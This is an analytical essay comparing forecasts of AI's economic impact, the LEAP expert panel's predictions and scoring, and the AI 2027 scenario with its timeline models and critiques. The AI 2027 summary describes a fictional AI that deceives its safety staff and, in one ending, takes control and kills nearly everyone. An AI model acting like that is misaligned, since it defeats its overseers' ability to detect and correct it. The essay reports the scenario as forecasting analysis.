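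The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and reached the opposite view, which Karger and colleagues quote: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts with their assumptions. The extra growth predicted ranges from 0.07 percentage points a year in Acemoglu's forecast to 30 in Epoch AI's GATE model.

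The top of the list supports this. A 2024 model by Korinek and Suh produces growth of 18 percent a year, with wages falling by about 85 percent, because it assumes that AI can do every task within 20 years. Acemoglu does not make this assumption. But forecasts that start from roughly the generative AI of 2023 also differ widely. The International Monetary Fund, using Acemoglu's method, expects 0.2 percentage points a year for Europe, and Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 for the United States.

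Which explanation looks bigger depends on whether the forecasts are compared by ratio or in percentage points. Forecasts that assume familiar AI run from 0.07 to 1.5, a factor of 21, and going from 1.5 to 30 is a factor of 20. The forecasts that assume familiar AI therefore account for about half of the range by ratio, but only 5 percent of it in percentage points. Cunningham's answer better explains why some people predict 30 percent growth. The economics matters more to a finance ministry choosing between forecasts of an extra 0.1 and 1.5 points, although these forecasts also differ on how many tasks current AI can do.

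The two studies also measure different things. Cunningham's list contains the output of models, and a model's authors may not believe its output. For example, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, does not personally predict 30 percent growth over the next ten years. The survey records beliefs, but few of its economists expect very fast growth, so it could hardly detect a difference between their views on AI and those of the other economists.

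Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid progress" may picture different AI. Each scenario covers both software and robots, and respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The researchers consider the effect of these differences small because most departures went in the same direction.

That defence works better for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030. One economist may assume that progress then stops and another that it continues for 20 years, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Some of the large disagreement about participation in 2050 may therefore be about AI progress. A finer scale of capability would help to settle this, and *The Curve & Economic Impacts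 of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists better capability metrics among the field's needs.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) divides the dispute differently, into three questions: whether AI can learn work that has no clear measure of success, whether regulation and liability will slow adoption, and whether AI can automate discovery. The last question falls on both sides of the survey's division, because the answer depends on both what AI can do as a researcher and how much growth new ideas produce.

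Existing data can test each part of this version. If AI is mastering hard tasks, pay gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining could explain. If institutions are resisting AI less, adoption should speed up in regulated fields such as health care. If AI is automating discovery, patents per dollar of research should rise. As of May 2026, none of these signs had clearly appeared, but the predictions of explosive growth concern later years.

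### Do the economists' reasons hold?

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. In 2024 workers used generative AI in about 3 percent of working hours. The median economist expects that share to reach 10 percent in 2030, or 8 percent if AI progresses slowly and 24 percent if it progresses rapidly. The rapid forecast is only 24 percent even though AI would by then surpass people at most tasks in that scenario.

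Given that pace of adoption, the growth forecast implies large productivity gains from using AI. Economists expect TFP to grow by 2 percent a year under rapid progress and 1 percent under slow progress, a difference of about 5 percent after five years. AI use differs between the two scenarios by 16 percent of working hours. With a labour share of 60 percent, the productivity formula implies a saving of 0.05 ÷ (0.16 × 0.60), or 0.52, in those hours. Read as a logarithm, as in Korinek and colleagues' version of the formula, that saving means AI makes people nearly 70 percent more productive while they use it, which is above most of the measured gains. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that the 2030 forecast depends mainly on how much people use AI, which statisticians can track.

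Economists also pointed to limits on energy, chips and construction. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. The economists expect AI to use 7.4 percent of American electricity in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, up from about 1 percent in 2024.

Both reasons are convincing for 2030 but much weaker for 2050. Twenty years is long enough to build power stations, and economists expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050 if progress is rapid. Yet their growth forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

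Demography can't explain much of this, so other reasons must matter more. If participation falls from 59 to 55 percent over 20 years, the workforce shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year relative to the adult population. Without rapid progress it would shrink by about 0.2 percent a year, so rapid progress adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the annual decline. Some economists mentioned trade wars, political unrest or catastrophes caused by AI, which are risks that could lower growth. Several doubted that a rich economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it contains no case of machines that surpass people at most tasks.

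### Weak points of the survey

Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3 percent) completed the survey, and the researchers later excluded 26 who did not meet their criteria. Weighting by experience and continent can't correct for differences in opinion between people who will spend eight hours on such a survey and people who won't. Of the 69 participants whom the summary calls "leading economists", only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers had hoped would supply 50, and 63 percent had never published in any of the top five journals. Most study growth and technology, which is arguably a better qualification than being well known.

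The small samples also make some differences between groups uncertain. For growth in 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median is 3.0 to 4.0 percent among economists and 3.5 to 7.0 percent among AI experts.

Respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to the past, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. Hiding the charts from a random half of respondents would test this. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the 3.5 percent reflects the charts rather than economic reasoning.

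For the pooled curves, the researchers capped growth at 10 percent a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. The cap does not affect the medians, but it reduces the extra growth that rapid progress appears to bring, and therefore the measured importance of disagreement about AI. This reduction is probably small for economists' 2030 forecasts and larger for AI experts' 2050 forecasts, many of which exceeded the cap.

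The survey closed before METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That finding makes the research part of the rapid scenario more plausible, but it is little evidence about robots. Opinion was already shifting in February 2026, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, answered an abridged version of the survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, up from 10 percent, but still forecast overall growth of 2.5 percent.

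Further news about AI capabilities would not change the economists' growth forecast much unless they also changed their minds about AI's economic effects. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept everything else the same, their growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 would rise from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. Economic data for 2030 will show whether they were right about those effects, but only for the scenario that happens. If progress is moderate, nobody will be able to score their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

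## A standing expert panel that forecasts 2040

Karger and colleagues surveyed their economists once. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about once a month and sometimes answer an old one again. The panel started in June 2025 and will continue until 2028. Several of its questions extend to 2040, and events have already made some of the answers out of date.

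### How the panel works

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch announcement, lists 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Much of the money came from a $1.07 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which counts the grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

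A typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and explains the forecasts in writing. For most quantities, panelists give a central estimate, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set out how the institute will score these. If *f* is the forecast, *q* is its percentile as a fraction and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is

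*q* × (*x* − *f*) if *x* is above *f*, and (1 − *q*) × (*f* − *x*) if *x* is below it.

For example, the median expert's low figure for the share of American work hours assisted by AI in 2030 is 9 percent. The penalty is 0.75 × 4, or 3, if the outcome is 5 percent, and 0.25 × 4, or 1, if it is 13 percent. Setting the low figure too high carries three times the penalty of setting it too low by the same amount, so panelists do best by stating the figure they believe.

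### What the panel expects

The table gives median forecasts from 2025.

| Quantity | Starting value | Experts, 2030 | Experts, 2040 | Superforecasters, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | – | – |
| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% | 30% | – |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | – | – |
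| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 0% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| New hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | about 7% | 7.8% | 10% |

The forecast for work hours may be too low because of an error in the background material. It gave panelists a starting value of 2 percent, from an early version of a study that was later revised to about 4.1 percent. Their forecast of 18 percent is nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one. Panelists who reasoned in multiples would have given a higher forecast if they had seen the revised figure. Karger and colleagues' economists expected only 10 percent, as did LEAP's public sample.

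The drug forecast can be partly checked well before 2040. It covers only drugs approved in 2039 or 2040, and a drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trials to approval. At that pace, most of these drugs will enter trials between 2028 and 2030, so a count of AI-discovered drugs in trials by then will give a first indication. However, the definition of an AI-discovered drug is loose. A drug counts if its discovery involved a significant use of AI that would probably not have happened without the technology available since 2022. A quarter of the experts expected at least 50 percent of the approved drugs to count, and another quarter expected 10 percent or less. Some panelists gave high figures because they expect every drug company to use AI this way by 2040, which would make the label nearly meaningless.

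The hiring forecast concerns a share that was 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023. Experts expect almost no recovery by 2040, but only some of them blame AI. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that others point to the wider economy, so the 7.8 percent figure can't be read as AI's effect on young workers.

For driverless taxis, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explained his method in an interview with Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed that the share would double every year from its level in late 2024:

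0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030.

The median expert gave 7.3 percent for 2027 and 20 percent for 2030. The two forecasts are close for 2030 but differ by a factor of three for 2027, so the 2027 data will be strong evidence about which path is right. Mayland expected rules that vary by city to slow the companies down.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. *Introducing LEAP* compares each pair of expert groups on each question and finds a statistically significant difference in 7.8 percent of cases, where about 5 percent would be expected by chance alone. The median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030. That is well below the 6.8 percent that past trends suggest, but much more optimistic than the predictions of mass unemployment from some heads of AI companies.

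The survey of June and July 2026 asked experts for forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. But panelists expect people's average rating of their own lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. They noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed this rating much.

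### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP asked about AI's overall importance in 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The scale rates inventions by their effect on society and is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
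| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

Panelists divide 100 percent probability among the levels. The average rating is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, then compared the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

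| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

If each level stood for ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' rise of 0.20 would mean 1.6 times the expected impact and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 about 2.5 times. These factors are only illustrative, because nobody has defined a unit of impact. The average change also combines large changes in both directions, since 15 percent of participants raised their rating by more than a full level and 11 percent lowered theirs by as much.

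The experts' forecasts shifted mostly towards level 8, which compares AI to electricity. Between the first and second surveys, the probability they put on level 8 or higher rose from 63 to 70 percent. The probability they put on level 9 or higher, which means a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, rose only from 32 to 35 percent. These figures include people who answered only once.

The institute will never score these answers, because it considers the question inherently subjective. The ratings are useful for tracking the same people's opinions over time, and they show superforecasters moving towards the experts' view.

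### Famous mathematical problems as a test

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by three dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The expert figures come from LEAP's report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and Mayland's figures come from his interview.

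| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

If the probability is spread evenly over time, the medians correspond to a 4 to 6 percent chance per year. Without AI, mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years, or 4 percent a year, so the median expert expected AI to do about as well.

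Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need another 12 to 18 months. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. Panelists with low forecasts replied that the problems require new concepts, whereas competition problems, which AI could already solve, take a gifted pupil an afternoon. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

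In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis had been roughly right about the date, although another company solved the problem first. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

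Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, according to Understanding AI, and superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said he "really did not see this coming at all" (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date from only 17 forecasters was December 2035 for a stricter event, in which an AI system solves a Millennium problem on its own and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024).

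**The question has not formally resolved.** LEAP's criteria require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. A majority of five specialists must then agree that AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such reports, the answer is "No". In early December 2026 the institute had not yet decided about the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof an announcement of historic significance but noted that the rules predate modern AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

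Mayland reads the criteria as requiring Clay's formal acceptance. Clay accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. On this reading, the question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "No", even though AI has already solved two of the problems. The question for 2030 could also resolve "No", because Clay took more than seven years after publication to award its only prize so far. The criteria could also be read more loosely, since they mention reports of a solution, not a prize.

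The five specialists may also find their part difficult. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. If Masullo's proof holds up, it would show that people could have settled the hypothesis without AI, but not that they could have found Claude's argument. LEAP's wording leaves unclear which of the two matters.

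This fine print affects the forecasts' scores. Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule, and if the answer is "No" his Brier score will be 0.0004, which is almost perfect. A panelist who foresaw both proofs but overlooked the rule and answered 90 percent would score 0.81. The scores would then depend more on careful reading than on insight into AI. Because of the rule, a low forecast from 2025 also doesn't necessarily show a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability.

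If panelists were instead simply forecasting when AI would solve a problem, the median expert's 10 percent by the end of 2027 implies a chance of about 5 percent by 20 November 2026. LEAP has asked dozens of questions, so a few surprises of this size would be normal even for a perfectly calibrated panel, and one event cannot show that 5 percent was wrong.

The proof can still shift trust between forecasters. The most optimistic tenth of experts gave at least 45 percent for 2027, which by the same calculation implies 26 percent or more by November 2026, about five times the median expert's estimate. A reader who trusted the two views equally before the proof should now favour the optimists by about five to one on this subject.

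The second solution strengthens the case. At a constant rate of about 4.5 percent a year, the chance of two solutions within 14 months of the survey would be roughly 1 in 700. The rate much more likely jumped as the models improved, as the optimists had argued it would. The same may not be true for drugs or hiring. Understanding AI points out that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

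### Other forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores have also tended to be too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where GPT-5.2 quickly reached the 33 percent forecast for 2030, the median expert had expected only 14 percent in 2026. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33 percent meant five problems out of 15. One problem more or fewer would change the score by almost seven points, which makes the miss a little less clear. Some panelists did expect faster progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60 percent by 2030.

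In spring 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the length of tasks, on METR's measure, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast amounts to a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. As in Epoch AI's case, continuing the trend was a sensible method, but it failed because the trend sped up.

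Investment also grew faster than expected. The median expert forecast that private investors worldwide would put $260 billion into AI in 2030. According to the Stanford figures, private AI investment in the United States alone exceeded that amount in 2025. Investment could fall before 2030, so the forecast may still prove accurate.

All three misses were in the same direction and concern things that companies can scale up quickly. They are a reason to adjust LEAP's forecasts of AI capability upwards, but much less of a reason to adjust its forecasts of drug approvals, which depend on trials, or companionship, which depends on habits.

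### A share of the panel reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much like those that Karger and colleagues used. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Outside readers noticed that panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

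A predicted share is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 95 percent of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 5 percent to see it even if it doesn't. The second panelist's expected share is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23.

Both panelists answer 23 percent, although one gives rapid progress no chance and the other gives it a one-in-five chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the second panelist does best by answering 23 percent. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 5 percent.

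The researchers asked in this way because nobody will be able to measure objectively in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can ask the panel and score everyone against the result. Critics suggested asking for both the probability and the expected share.

About three weeks after publication, the institute corrected its report and the launch announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This fixes the description but cannot show what panelists meant by their answers, and at least one respondent later admitted to answering as if the question asked for a probability. The old version also remains in places, including an automatic summary below the corrected *Introducing LEAP* that still gives 23 percent as the chance of very rapid progress.

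The same readers objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, which left no suitable option for people who expected less. A member of the research team replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists who disagree this much about what AI can already do will also mean different things by the same forecast.

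Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post about a later survey left out qualifications that appear in the full report. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people compare them with AI, but its advice to read the full report is sound for every LEAP result.

### Numbers and essays

Canvasses such as Elon University's on 2040 instead invite experts to describe the future in essays. An essayist can raise a consequence that no survey designer thought of and explain how one change leads to another. But nobody can score an essay that predicts "profound" change, and a reader comparing two essays can't tell whether the writers disagree or just have different styles. Counting how many essayists are worried doesn't help much, because someone worried about a 5 percent risk counts the same as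 someone worried about a 60 percent risk.

LEAP collects some of the same material. For example, panelists argued in their written reasons for the 2050 growth forecasts that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual path out of poverty for poorer ones, although they hadn't been asked about this. One commenter on the launch announcement wanted more of this material and less reliance on numbers, because they doubted that experts are calibrated well enough for their dates to be informative.

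The institute has also used open answers to write better questions. It first asked panelists to name the main weaknesses of AI systems in their own words and grouped the replies into seven weaknesses. It then asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. The median expert expected 20 percent of the panel to still consider poor long-term memory serious, and 55 percent to still consider the inability of AI systems to judge their own thinking and keep learning serious. The institute wanted to forecast a share of the panel in this case, and it reported the answers as shares.

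## AI 2027, a detailed story built on a timeline model

LEAP's panelists put probabilities on separate events and seldom have to explain how one would lead to the next, as a narrative scenario must. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known such scenario about AI, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean are the other authors.

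### The story

The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that sets out to automate its own research. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable assistants. By early 2026 they write much of the company's code, and its research runs about 50 percent faster. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and soon afterwards a newer model writes software better than any of the company's engineers. By September 2027 an AI system does AI research better than any person, and the company makes about as much progress in a week as it once made in a year.

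The company's safety staff then find signs that this system is deceiving them. Someone leaks their memo, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system because China is only months behind. AI systems come to run the economy and the armed forces, build a robot workforce, and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the system down, brings in outside researchers and builds a successor whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

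### What the authors claim for it

Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They are less sure of the year than their title suggests. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year for the decisive events, but that it was no longer his median, and that other authors expected them later still. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they expected slower progress in about four out of five cases.

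Lifland defended the amount of detail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but working through a specific one produces hypotheses that people can examine, even if each is unlikely. Kokotajlo also uses the story to forecast. He writes down a detailed path, waits, checks whether the world is roughly following it and how fast, and then shifts his dates to match. He wrote a similar essay in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". He and his colleagues say it correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

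### From task length to a date

The dates rest on a model with two steps. One version of the first step extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. If *H* is today's horizon, *H*\* is the threshold and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*).

METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can complete tasks up to 3.1 hours long with 80 percent success. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the length of software and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. A threshold of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 645 times the Mythos figure, so reaching it would take 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it 37 months after April 2026, in May 2029.

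The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and doubling times. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | August 2029 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2031 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
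| Three working years (6,000 hours) | August 2032 | November 2029 | July 2028 |

The same measurement therefore gives dates almost five years apart. New data will narrow the range of plausible doubling times fairly soon, since by December 2026 the horizon would be about 12 hours on the four-month trend and about 7 hours on the seven-month trend. The threshold is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does.

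The second step concerns what happens after coding is automated. The model estimates how long people alone would need to get from there to AI that can do all of AI research, then divides by the speed-up that AI provides. A commenter on the blog Interconnects who finds the argument plausible puts the human-only time at perhaps five years. Suppose AI makes research five times as fast at the start of that stretch and 25 times as fast at the end, with the speed-up growing steadily as the work gets done. The stretch then takes

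5 years × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(25/5) = 0.5 years,

which is about how long it takes in the story. If AI only doubled the speed of research throughout, it would take two and a half years, and the story would run into 2029. In 2025 there was almost nothing to measure this multiplier against, so the second half of 2027 in the story had much weaker support than the first.

### titotal's critique

Two and a half months after the scenario came out, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) published the most thorough attack on the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

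The main target was the shrinking doubling time, which the authors called superexponential growth and considered about as likely as steady doubling. If each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months, 20 take 40 and 30 take 43, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45. Raising the threshold from ten doublings to 20, which makes it about a thousand times higher, therefore delays the date by about ten months, and raising it another thousandfold adds less than four. With steady doubling, each thousandfold increase would add 45 months.

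This is why some of the model's inputs hardly affect its result. In the superexponential case, starting from a far shorter horizon or requiring a far longer one can still give a date before the end of the decade. The shape of the curve determines the date, and titotal argued that the authors had given little reason for choosing that shape. Another objection was that the curve, when extended back in time, fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

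There is a reasonable case for some acceleration. A person who can complete a one-year project can probably complete a two-year one, so the later doublings may require less new skill than the early ones. This supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or justify the 10 percent figure.

The authors answered titotal's questions, and Lifland released a revised model in June 2025. Titotal thought the revision resolved some of the objections but not most of them. The authors also replied that publishing a flawed model lets readers see where the dates come from and lets critics correct it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, largely accepts the technical points. Its writer had earlier run the authors' code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the assumption of such growth looked suspicious.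 *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sides with the authors on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded a closer fit to past data than a forecast needs.

Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. It gave December 2028 as the median date for AI that codes better than the best engineers, but he set his own forecast later, at 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks better. In the story, AI reaches that level in March 2027, earlier than both dates.

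A newer objection to the time horizon is that METR measures it on tasks with a result that a computer can mark, which most office work doesn't have. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Anthropic, where METR found the fastest progress, has not published comparable data, so the critique provides little evidence about that company.

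### How the predictions have held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, but they considered that a worse measure.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
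|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The benchmark miss is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72 percent when the story came out. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13 points, but the score rose by only 2.5.

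The grade for the time horizon forecast depends heavily on whether growth is compared with the model or with the published graph. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph would conclude that progress was a third slower than forecast, even though the model was about right.

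Most of the descriptions of 2025 were accurate. Companies advertised agents that could order food or book a trip, few people used them, and coding agents spread quickly among programmers. The story did worse on politics. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI companies and making computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the authors accept that nothing like this seems to have happened. They say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. The story also has OpenBrain protecting itself against organised criminals better than Anthropic and OpenAI do, if attacks by AI agents count.

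The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent comes mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors estimated in February that this speed-up had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mostly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story. One of the authors replied to the blog that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect real use, had since overtaken the prediction.

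In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. A pace like this makes sense only for quantities that rise steadily. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no events, such as whether China's government merges its AI companies, so a story can be "75 percent on track" while its politics are wrong.

### Newer models and newer dates

The authors replaced the original model in December 2025 and now update their forecasts every few months. Their main milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

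In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the horizon's assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three working years to one. In the simple calculation above, these two changes bring the date forward by about 20 months. His actual median moved by a similar amount, from late 2029 to mid-2028. About a third of the 20 months comes from the lower threshold, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

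By August they preferred a different quantity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and 20 at the point where AI can do without human programmers. The wait is

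5 months × log₂(19/1) = 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. The starting value is uncertain here as well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who benefit most from AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

The authors combine this method with two others, based on the time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, and then use their judgement to adjust the result. Their August forecasts for the automated coder were as follows.

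| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already believed. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no pause by companies or governments.

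METR's report on Anthropic changed the dates again in November. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the doubling in pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put the world five months ahead of the story on the quantity that lagged furthest behind it in February. Either the speed-up grew abruptly or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

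All the authors of the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it as AI with which a company would rather work alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

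| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
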